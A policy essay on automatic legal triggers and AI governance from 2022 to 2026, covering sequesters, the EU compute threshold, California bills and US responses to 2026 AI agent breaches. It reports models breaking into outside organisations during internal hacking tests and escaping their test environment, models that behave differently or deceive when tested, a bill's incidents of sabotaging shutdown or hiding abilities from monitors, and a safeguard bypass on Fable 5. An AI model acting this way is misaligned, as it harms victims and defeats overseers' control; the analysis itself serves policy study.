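| Deficit sequester (1985) | The forecast deficit exceeds the year's target | Comptroller general, later the White House's budget office | Spending cuts |
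| Medicare funding warning (2003) | For two years running, forecasts show general tax revenue paying for over 45 percent of Medicare within seven years | Medicare's trustees | The president must propose a law |
| Medicare payment board (2010) | Forecast spending per patient grows faster than a target | Medicare's chief actuary | The board's savings take effect unless Congress finds equal ones |
| Deficit sequester (2011) | No law saving $1.2 trillion by 15 January 2012 | None needed | Spending cuts from 2013 |
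| World Bank pandemic bonds (2017) | Deaths, spread between countries, growth in cases and 12 weeks since the outbreak began | A risk-modelling firm | Money for poor countries |

Extended unemployment benefits have the longest record. The standard indicator counts people who are claiming regular benefits, so it falls when people use up those benefits, even though the programme is meant for them. In the 2001 recession, few states reached the threshold. In 1992 Congress had offered states a better indicator, the total unemployment rate, but most did not adopt it until the federal government agreed in 2009 to pay the whole cost. Unemployment also had to be higher than it had been two years before, so after a long slump states began to lose the benefits while jobs were still scarce. Congress let them compare with three years before instead, which delayed the losses, but by the end of 2012 almost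 no state qualified, although national unemployment was 7.9 percent.

A modelling firm with no discretion and little reason to favour either side certified whether the World Bank's pandemic bonds should pay out. Investors earned high interest and would lose some of their money if a serious epidemic struck. For a coronavirus, the conditions included at least 250 deaths in eligible countries, at least 20 of them outside the country with the most deaths, and cases that were still growing. The Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, but the bonds paid nothing because nearly all the deaths were in one country. The firm did not confirm that COVID-19 met the conditions until 17 April 2020, five weeks after the World Health Organization had called it a pandemic. About $196 million then went to 64 countries, an average of roughly $3 million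 each. The bonds were supposed to supply money early, when a small sum can still contain an outbreak. Requiring a set number of deaths made the conditions easy to verify but delayed the payment.

### Reluctant certifiers and legislatures that cancel

The 1985 deficit law relied on forecasts, and after 1987 the forecaster worked for the president, whose programmes would suffer if the forecast deficit was too large. The law did not require further cuts if the forecast later proved too optimistic. For fiscal year 1990, the target was $100 billion and the actual deficit was $221 billion. Those who decide whether a condition has been met may also hesitate for diplomatic reasons. The World Health Organization declared the West African Ebola outbreak an international emergency in August 2014, more than four months after Guinea had reported it. Earlier that summer, senior officials had worried that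 a declaration would anger the countries affected.

Legislatures have cancelled triggers more often than certifiers have blocked them. Congress relaxed the deficit law's targets in 1987, then replaced the whole scheme in 1990 because the required cuts had become so deep. After the first Medicare funding warning in 2007, President Bush sent Congress a bill, but the House voted to switch off its own fast procedure for considering it. Later warnings have not led to a law either. The Medicare payment board never had any members, because opponents attacked it from the start and no president nominated anyone. Its trigger also never fired, since Medicare spending grew more slowly than expected. Congress abolished the board in February 2018.

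The 2011 sequester is a more complicated case, because the lawmakers who designed it hoped it would never take effect. They made the cuts painful to both parties to force a compromise. The parties failed to reach one, and after a two-month postponement the cuts began in March 2013, taking about $85 billion out of that year's budget. In April the FAA put air traffic controllers on unpaid leave, which delayed flights across the country. Congress passed a remedy for the controllers within a week. Other programmes got no relief until December, and Congress raised the spending limits again in 2015, 2018 and 2019. Still, the government spent less than it would have without the trigger.

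Only the unemployment trigger has lasted for decades, and it pays people money. The deficit and Medicare triggers imposed losses on groups that could lobby against them. A trigger that restricted AI companies would also impose losses, and if it interrupted a popular service, the most visible users would probably get exemptions first, as air travellers did. Still, a legislature is less likely to abandon a measure if it must openly repeal it than if it only has to do nothing, so a trigger can make a postponed measure more likely to take effect, though not certain to.

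### How often an AI trigger would be right

Suppose Congress passes a law that restricts frontier models automatically if a certain warning sign appears. As in the earlier examples, the threat has a 20 percent chance of being real. If it is real, the trigger detects it 80 percent of the time. If it isn't, the trigger has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each year for five years. These figures are invented.

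Chance of a correct firing = 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16

Chance of a false alarm = 0.8 × (1 − 0.95⁵) ≈ 0.18

When the trigger fires, it is therefore right only about 47 percent of the time (0.16 out of 0.34). Even with a 5 percent error rate, false alarms are common because the error has five chances to occur and the threat is usually absent. If the chance of a real threat were only 5 percent, about 16 percent of firings would be correct.

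A trigger that is wrong half the time can still be worth having if the threat is serious enough. Using the earlier figures (a cost of 10 and a benefit of 100, of which the law secures 70 percent), a correct firing is worth 60. If a needless restriction also costs 10, the trigger is worth 7.8 overall. Leaving the decision to Congress is worth 4.8 if Congress responds to half of the threats it detects and passes a law of the same quality. This comparison favors Congress because it assumes that Congress never reacts to false alarms, but the trigger is still better unless a needless restriction costs more than about 27.

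A halt to widely used models could easily cost more than that. If the cost is 30, the trigger is worth only 4.2, and Congress does better to wait. One solution is to have independent reviewers examine the evidence before the full restriction applies. If they confirm 90 percent of real threats and reject 80 percent of false alarms, the restriction is justified about 80 percent of the times it applies. However, the law then catches 72 percent of real threats instead of 80, and the review takes time. Lighter requirements can cover that time. When the trigger is met, the developer must keep its logs, admit inspectors and stop expanding the use of the model for 30 days. The full restriction follows only if the reviewers confirm the danger.

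In the table, the assumed loss is 30 from a needless full restriction and 2 from the temporary hold. A review without a hold is assumed to lose a further 20 percent of the benefit through delay.

| Design | Full restriction is justified | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Full restriction at once | 47% of the time | 4.2 |
| Second check, no hold | 80% | 4.7 |
| Second check with a temporary hold | 80% | 6.9 |

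The second check helps only if it is independent. If the reviewers had to rely on the same logs that set off the alarm, and so let 80 percent of false alarms through, the restriction would be justified only half the time.

### The EU's computing threshold

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already has a rule that takes effect when training a model uses enough computing. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer must then test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold or change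 the threshold without a new statute.

Anyone can check the number for some models. A common estimate multiplies a model's parameters by the number of training tokens (pieces of words), then by six. Meta published both figures for its largest Llama 3.1 model, which had 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold. When a developer publishes neither figure, the Commission has to rely on the notification or demand records.

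The amount of computing used in training is a rough guide to danger, however. Better training methods let a developer produce the same abilities with less computing. A company can train a small model on a large one's answers, or let a model reason for longer before it replies, and the count does not fully capture either. The threshold also covers harmless large models. These errors are tolerable because the action it triggers is mild, but few people would accept an automatic shutdown based on the same number.

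### Triggers based on incidents

A law could instead take effect only after something goes wrong. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, designed eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and applied them to ten cases. Five cases called for escalation, two for an alert and three for no action. The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events, such as a Chinese-linked group's use of an AI coding tool for espionage, and less well on harms that built up from many small ones. At the peak of one episode, users of the chatbot Grok made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. No single image would have reached the threshold, so the assessors had to group them. The final classification also seems to depend partly on judgement, since, according to the paper, this case passed the severity test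 but did not reach the required level in any single category of harm.

Laws already in force have similar gaps. Gomez and colleagues point out that under California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to harm such as death or injury. By then it would be too late to get the weights back. Gomez and colleagues propose requiring immediate escalation, without waiting for harm, if a model has helped someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, if someone has stolen its weights, or if the developer has lost control of it. The precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that countries must always report a case of smallpox.

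Some harms have no starting point, so a law triggered by their existence would always be in effect. For example, OpenAI has estimated that roughly 500,000 people who use ChatGPT each week show signs of risk for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues suggest that the trigger should instead be an abnormal rise in harm, similar to how banks track losses from fraud. This would first require agreed definitions and several years of comparable data.

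*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a trigger that doesn't rely on a fixed threshold. Before releasing a frontier model, its developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model is safe to release. For example, it might claim that the model cannot help an engineer without security training to find and exploit a software flaw. Any event that weakened one of the claims would count as an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to report it to a government agency. The agency could then help contain the danger, investigate, and make all relevant developers improve their safeguards. This would cover near misses, which a threshold based on deaths or dollars would leave out. But the developer writes the claims, and vague or modest claims are harder to weaken, so the agency would need the power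 to reject a poor case. The scheme also starts at public release, so it would not have covered the unreleased model among the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare emergency powers that take effect automatically under defined conditions. These would let officials demand data and impose temporary restrictions. They also want courts to be able to review how officials use these powers.

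### Companies' own if-then commitments

AI companies have written triggers into their own safety policies. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards a model must have once it reaches them. According to the paper, these policies contain firm commitments to halt or withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards.

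In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not make them safe by its own standards. It dropped that pledge in a new version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported at the time, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic instead promised public roadmaps for safety and regular reports on risk.

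Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also said that tests no longer showed clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a single company could not achieve the strictest safeguards alone. Critics replied that the pledge had been valuable because it was supposed to hold under competitive pressure. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

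Both sides have a point. In Tan's model of an AI race, holding back a system achieves nothing if a rival is about to release an equally risky one. But competition was foreseeable in 2023, and a commitment that ends when rivals catch up protects least when a race is most dangerous. The company also held the evidence, judged whether the threshold had been reached, carried out the required action and could rewrite the rule, so nobody else could stop it from cancelling the commitment.

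Mengesha proposes that companies and governments file their if-then plans in a public authority's registry, with standard formats and dates, so that each can see how the others would respond to a given scenario. A company could also post a bond and lose it if it failed to act when its own condition was met. He acknowledges that if triggers are set badly, false alarms create pressure to relax the standard and missed alarms let harm accumulate. For the bond to work, someone other than the company would have to decide whether the condition had been met.

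### Which AI indicators outsiders can certify

| Indicator | Who holds the evidence | Could an outsider certify it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of a model's weights | Anyone | Yes |
| Computing used in training | The developer and any cloud company it rents from | Roughly, and accurately with access to records |
| Damage to an outside victim | The victim and its investigators | Yes for the damage, often not for the AI's part in it |
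| Dangerous abilities of a released model | Anyone who can test it | Mostly, though a model may behave differently when it detects a test |
| Dangerous abilities of an unreleased model | The developer | Only if the developer grants access |
| Loss of control inside a developer's systems | The developer | No |
| Gradual harm to users | Developers, and to some extent health services | Not reliably |

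Only developers can see most of the indicators that would give the earliest warning. Gomez and colleagues note that developers also have the least incentive to report them. Even after the Hugging Face breach, which had an outside victim, METR depended on OpenAI's logs. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that third parties could watch for unusual behaviour through public interfaces, much as financial regulators watch markets. They admit that this gives only a partial view, and it would reveal nothing about a model that the developer uses only internally.

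Computing is therefore a reasonable trigger for reporting and testing duties, and serious damage to an outsider could trigger a short hold while investigators establish the cause. Stricter measures triggered by an unreleased model's abilities or a loss of control would first need a law that gives inspectors access. Until inspectors have that access, Congress could use a condition that is easy to verify, as it did in 2011, when the trigger was the absence of a law. A temporary limit on a model could apply automatically if its developer had not filed an independent safety assessment by a set date or had refused to let inspectors see its logs. The agency would have to show only that the assessment or the access was missing, not that the model was dangerous.

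## The AI policy window after ChatGPT, 2022 to 2025

Governments have already had one policy window for frontier AI, which opened without a disaster or a legal trigger after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By January, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*). In *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing*, Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025) apply Kingdon's framework and treat the launch as a focusing event, which they think gave the largest technology companies even more power. The launch does not meet Birkland's stricter definition of a focusing event because it caused no sudden, concentrated harm. The episode therefore shows how much progress governments make on AI policy when a product and experts' warnings attract the kind of attention that usually follows a disaster.

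### Warnings, forums and an executive order

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking developers to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. On 16 May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable models. Two weeks later, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

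These warnings changed the problem stream, but Congress had no agreed proposal in the policy stream. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues held nine AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023, where executives, researchers and union leaders talked to senators behind closed doors. Schumer said that when he asked the first group whether government should have a role in regulating AI, everyone raised a hand. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had just published an outline of a licensing law. But the forums led only to a roadmap, published in May 2024, less than six months before the presidential election. It called for $32 billion a year for AI research and development and left the committees to draft rules.

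Congress found it easier to legislate on harms that already had victims. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2.

President Biden acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 30 October 2023 that used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report to the government. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required them to disclose their training plans, how they protected a model's weights, and the results of their safety tests. This applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, presumably because a small model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen. The order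 gave officials information but no power to stop a release. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not completed the rule when Biden left office.

Two days after Biden signed the order, Britain opened an international summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute to test frontier models. The American institute later made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer. Companies also made voluntary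 pledges. In July 2023 seven of them promised the White House that outsiders would test their models before release, and in May 2024 sixteen promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks.

### How rules for models entered the EU's AI Act

The European Union was better prepared because the European Commission had already proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal regulated particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, so it barely covered general-purpose models, on which thousands of products might depend. Uuk (2026) recounts in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that the Future of Life Institute and others warned of this gap in August 2021. Slovenia and France, which chaired the member states' talks in turn, then began to work on it. Uuk is the institute's head of European policy and helped shape the rules, so he has a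 stake in this account. But the member states agreed on some duties for general-purpose systems around the time ChatGPT came out, which was too early for its popularity to explain them.

ChatGPT made the gap urgent, and in June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a position with separate duties for foundation models, the large models that companies adapt for many purposes. The politics stream changed on 10 November, when France, Germany and Italy refused to accept tighter rules for these models and the talks stalled, according to Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023). The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributes their change of position to pressure from AI companies in their own countries. The three governments asked for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in a joint paper, described in Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future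 AI regulation* (2023).

The Commission offered a weaker text that kept stricter duties for the most powerful models. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after a 36-hour session, and Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. The model rules probably survived because they were part of a much larger law, and the three governments could not easily have blocked them without risking more than two years of work on the rest of it. The negotiators also faced a deadline in the European elections of June 2024.

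The Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, which nearly a thousand participants helped draft. The Commission published the code in July 2025, and officials can revise it without amending the Act.

### A veto, an election and a summit

California's legislature passed SB 1047 while Congress was still discussing principles. The Assembly approved it in August 2024 by 49 votes to 15. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) lists Elon Musk among the bill's supporters and Nancy Pelosi among its opponents. The politics stream had become less favourable since 2023 because AI companies and investors had organised against the bill. Governor Newsom vetoed it, but noted in his veto message that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days. He also pointed to the guidance on national security risks that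 the federal AI Safety Institute was preparing, but less than four months later that institute was under the control of a president with different views.

Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's order and repealed it on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The election had replaced the people who were acting on the evidence of danger, though the evidence itself had not weakened. On the day of the inauguration, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. Its release affected the problem stream too, because many politicians now saw falling behind China as the main risk.

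Three weeks later, the organisers of the next summit, in Paris, called it the AI Action Summit, whereas Bletchley had been the AI Safety Summit. Vice President J.D. Vance warned at the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration. EU governments endorsed it, but ORF Middle East notes that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen also called for less red tape and announced a €200 billion investment package. That week the Commission also said it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI.

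Britain's institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and stopped working on bias to focus on crime and national security. In June the American institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told to test models for security risks and resist burdensome foreign regulation. Britain's Labour government had promised in July 2024 to place binding requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

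### The attempt to stop the states

With no comprehensive federal law, the states became the main source of new American AI rules. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, counted 1,102 AI-related bills in 2025. Only a dozen, in nine states, were safety bills like SB 1047, but the industry could use the total to argue that it faced a patchwork of conflicting laws.

In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Republican governors and state attorneys general objected to losing their powers. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who wanted to keep state protections for children and musicians, negotiated a five-year version with Senator Ted Cruz but then withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

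That margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption. Cruz himself voted for removal after the compromise collapsed, but Tran (2025) reports in *Governing Frontier AI* that he vowed to revive the idea. House leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill in the autumn and failed. The difficulty of passing any AI law in Congress, which had prevented a federal safety statute, also kept Congress from overriding the states' statutes.

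On 11 December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It argued that some state laws regulate beyond the state's borders, and that Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to give false results. The order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states and told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. But a president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the states' laws stayed in force unless Congress, a court or a regulator with the necessary authority displaced them.

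### Which measures lasted

| Measure | Legal form | Who could undo it | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU model rules | EU regulation | Parliament and the member states, after a Commission proposal | In force since August 2025, with fines to follow a year later |
| SB 53 (California) | State statute | The state legislature, Congress or a court | Signed, effective on 1 January 2026 |
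| RAISE Act (New York) | State statute | The state legislature, Congress or a court | Signed, with amendments agreed |
| Safety institutes | Offices within the executive | Ministers or the president | Open, with new names and missions |
| Executive Order 14110 | Presidential order | The president | Revoked |
| Companies' pledges | Promises | Each company | Still on paper, with no regulator to enforce them |

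Measures lasted better when more people had to agree to undo them. But this comparison covers only a few measures over a few years, and a statute can lose force without being repealed. Colorado's legislators, for example, postponed their 2024 law before it took effect. The EU's model rules applied for a year before the Commission could fine anyone for breaking them. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, order a model off the market and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. According to Uuk, the AI Office, which enforces the rules, has more than 125 staff. Meta refused to sign the code of practice, and Musk's company xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, but both still have to obey the Act.

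The AI safety institutes probably survived because they could not block a model's release and so threatened nobody. Governments that disliked regulation still wanted to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack. Changing an institute's mission was also easier than closing it and losing its staff.

Pledges lasted best where a legislature wrote them into law. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, as a few companies already did voluntarily. Without a law, a company can drop a pledge, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its promise to pause.

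New York's RAISE Act became weaker between passage and signature. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on condition of amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

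### Did the window open too early?

Anton Leicht, a doctoral researcher who also works on AI policy, argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* in December 2024 that AI safety advocates had tried to do too much with this window. Leicht (2024) notes that it opened before most of the serious harms had appeared, so legislators had to regulate systems that did not yet exist. He thinks this caused three problems. People who gave vivid warnings lost credibility when nothing happened soon afterwards. The rules were unpopular because they imposed paperwork immediately but would bring benefits only later. And the bills united opponents, who would already be organised against the next one. Leicht would have concentrated on building up the safety institutes and left the fight over binding rules until the risks were more tangible. He admits that this advice is less persuasive if AI could become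 very dangerous without medium-sized accidents first.

The earlier model can account for the harm done by a failed campaign. In the usual example, a perfect law passed now is worth 10, and leaving it to a later Congress is worth 6. Suppose that a failed campaign lowers the chance of later action from 50 to 40 percent, which reduces the value of waiting to 4.8. The campaign then needs at least a 23 percent chance of success to be worthwhile. If failure lowers the chance of later action to 25 percent, the campaign needs a 43 percent chance. If the early law would secure only 80 percent of the benefit, it is worth 6, the same as waiting, so campaigning for it now would never be the better choice. These figures are invented, but they show that Leicht's argument depends on both how much a defeat lowers the chance of later action and how good the early law would have been.

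Later events support only part of Leicht's argument. He expected SB 1047's critics to renew their opposition when safety legislation was next proposed. OpenAI, Meta and Google did lobby against SB 53, but Tran reports that several opponents of SB 1047 praised the new bill, including Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser. Leicht's example of a damaging warning was the claim that AI could help people make biological weapons, which had limited evidence when he wrote. In April 2025 OpenAI said its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. By May Anthropic had added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The warnings now look early rather than wrong, although these are the companies' own assessments and don't prove that anyone had come to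 harm.

In a later essay, *The New AI Policy Frontier*, Leicht blames incentives for most of the failures. Developers wanted to release products quickly, governments wanted their own AI industries to compete, and armed forces wanted models that would not refuse orders. If these pressures defeated the early bills, better timing might not have saved them. Waiting could even have made matters worse, since the industry gains money and influence every year.

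A second group of researchers thinks that early action is valuable because first choices tend to last. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, cite the internet, where early technical decisions persisted after their risks became apparent. They want governments to require more transparency now, so that later rules can draw on better evidence. Leicht considers the institutes the main success of the period, so he agrees about building capacity early, though not about adopting binding rules early. The institutes' staff can test models and advise ministers during the next crisis. That is a good reason to have founded them in 2023, but it does not show that SB 1047's shutdown duty was worth passing in 2024.

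Opponents of the early bills would say that the veto protected Californians from bad rules. They argued that a full shutdown was technically infeasible and would hinder open-source development, because a developer cannot switch off copies that other people hold. However, the Los Angeles Times article *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) describes the shutdown requirement as covering only models that developers "directly control". Their objection to the computing threshold was stronger. Bommasani and colleagues report that much of the progress in the months after the veto came from methods that a count of training operations does not capture, so a threshold fixed in 2024 would soon have been outdated.

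### How California tried again

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, though no disaster had reopened the window. After the veto, he had asked a group of academics for advice. Senator Wiener rewrote his proposal to follow their June 2025 report, which gave the policy stream a text the governor could accept. The defeat of the moratorium in July left states free to legislate, and *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) cites the federal government's failure to act as a reason for the law.

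The new law requires much less of developers than the old bill would have.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown capability | Required before training | Not required |
| Independent audits | Every year | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of computing, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

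For a model that cost $1 billion in computing to train, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $100 million to $1 million. SB 53 does cover risks from models that a company uses only internally, and it protects employees who report dangers.

New information from that year explains few of these changes. Bommasani and colleagues found that evidence of several dangers had grown since the veto, including signs that models could deceive the people testing them, yet the duties became weaker. Newsom had objected to judging models by their size and cost, but SB 53 still applies to those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The academics had recommended outside checks on companies' claims. A draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement late in the process, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.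 Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law reflects what California's "political process accepted". In the model's terms, the legislature acted again, but what it passed probably secures a smaller share of the benefit than SB 1047 would have, unless the provisions it dropped would have done more harm than good.

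In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) see more value in the result, as a blueprint for transparency that generates evidence. Singer was a lead writer of the report behind the law, so he is not a neutral judge. But incident reports could help legislators decide whether to restore the shutdown duty, which would require another vote. Even changing the law's definitions would require a vote, because the final law only lets a state agency recommend changes, while an earlier draft let the attorney general make them by regulation.

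California also had unusually good conditions for a second attempt. The same senator could bring his bill back to the same governor, and their party still controlled the legislature. In Washington, where power had changed hands, some 2023 policies took longer to return and came back as voluntary measures. According to the Congressional Research Service, an order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 contains tasks similar to those in Executive Order 14110. Biden's order required developers to report their test results, while Trump's invites them to give the government up to 30 days to examine a new model before they share it with other trusted partners.

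## What governments did after the AI agent breaches of 2026

ChatGPT's popularity and experts' warnings opened an earlier policy window, but the one in July 2026 opened because AI systems had attacked organisations. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in by an AI agent, and on 21 July OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, having done it during an internal test of their hacking ability. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests.

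These events came much closer to Birkland's idea of a focusing event than the launch of ChatGPT did. They were sudden and had identifiable victims, and the public and lawmakers heard of them at almost the same time. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said in a statement released by Lori Trahan's office that this was "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". But the victims were organisations, nobody died, and there was little for television to show. The following months are the closest test so far of whether governments can adopt a postponed AI measure after a shock.

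### The June order against Anthropic

The most forceful American action of the summer, the Commerce Department's export order of 12 June against Anthropic, came before the breach. According to Anthropic, whose account appears in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), officials issued the order after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The method let a model meant for general use find security flaws and show how to exploit them.

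On this account, officials acted on evidence of what a model could do, without waiting for an attack. They needed no vote, and no new law limited how long the order could last or specified what they had to prove.

### Two bills on 23 July

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, House members introduced two bills on frontier AI: Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act, and the FRONTIER Act from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

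The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan published on 4 June. The draft also covered research funding, school curricula and job training, so as a single bill it could have gone to eight House committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte and Trahan split it into separate bills, eleven of which cleared the Science Committee in July. The safety rules went to the Energy and Commerce Committee as the FRONTIER Act.

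The table compares the AI Kill Switch Act with the FRONTIER Act as introduced, which the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office describes.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Companies that offer others a system developed with over $100 million of computing and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for companies above set levels of revenue and AI spending |
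| Main duties | Keep the ability to stop the system, and report incidents | Publish information about models and report incidents. Large developers also need a safety framework and yearly audits, and the largest need a licensed outside verifier |
| Who may order a halt | The secretary of homeland security | The secretary of commerce |
| When | After a covered incident | On finding an imminent catastrophic risk |
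| For how long | No limit | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one, renewable on a fresh finding |
| Maximum fine | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an order | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an order |
| State safety laws | Left in place | No new state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting |

Under the Kill Switch Act, an official could not order a shutdown until an incident had occurred, even with good evidence of coming harm. Incidents include a model sabotaging a shutdown order, hiding an ability from its monitors, or doing something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime.

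The FRONTIER Act allows an order before any harm occurs, but only if the secretary finds an impending risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. This would become the only ground on which any federal official could restrict a frontier model for posing an imminent catastrophe. A future secretary could not use export law for that purpose, a limit that critics of the June order might want.

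The FRONTIER Act would probably have worked better against the Hugging Face breach than the Kill Switch Act would have. It covers models that a company uses only internally, and it requires developers to report a loss of control. The Kill Switch Act might not have applied at all, because it excludes testing. It defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, but it does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could have argued that the whole episode was a structured test.

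The breach had little influence on the text of either bill. The Kill Switch Act's draft predates OpenAI's disclosure by eight days, and *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Jay Obernolte, 2026) traces the FRONTIER Act to the June framework. Moran had also introduced a reporting bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 25 June. The breach drew attention to all three bills, but their sponsors did not have time to rewrite them in response.

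### September in Washington

In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating their own bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises Reuters reporting based on aides and a lobbyist. The bill would give developers a duty of care, a legal obligation to build their models to avoid catastrophes. Officials could block the release of certain unsafe models, subject to a challenge in court, and the bill would override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted on a role for government experts. They had not published the bill's text by 14 September.

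Cruz had also cancelled a markup (a committee session to amend and vote on a bill) that he had scheduled before the August recess. He wanted to concentrate on child safety, an issue with many known victims and angry parents.

The House had not yet voted on the FRONTIER Act or the eleven Science Committee bills. On 16 September Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, joined 106 colleagues in asking Speaker Johnson to cancel the recess and hold a vote. Obernolte was already planning for the recess to go ahead. He hoped for a hearing in November and thought leaders could combine the measures into one bill for a vote in December. According to Saxena, Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

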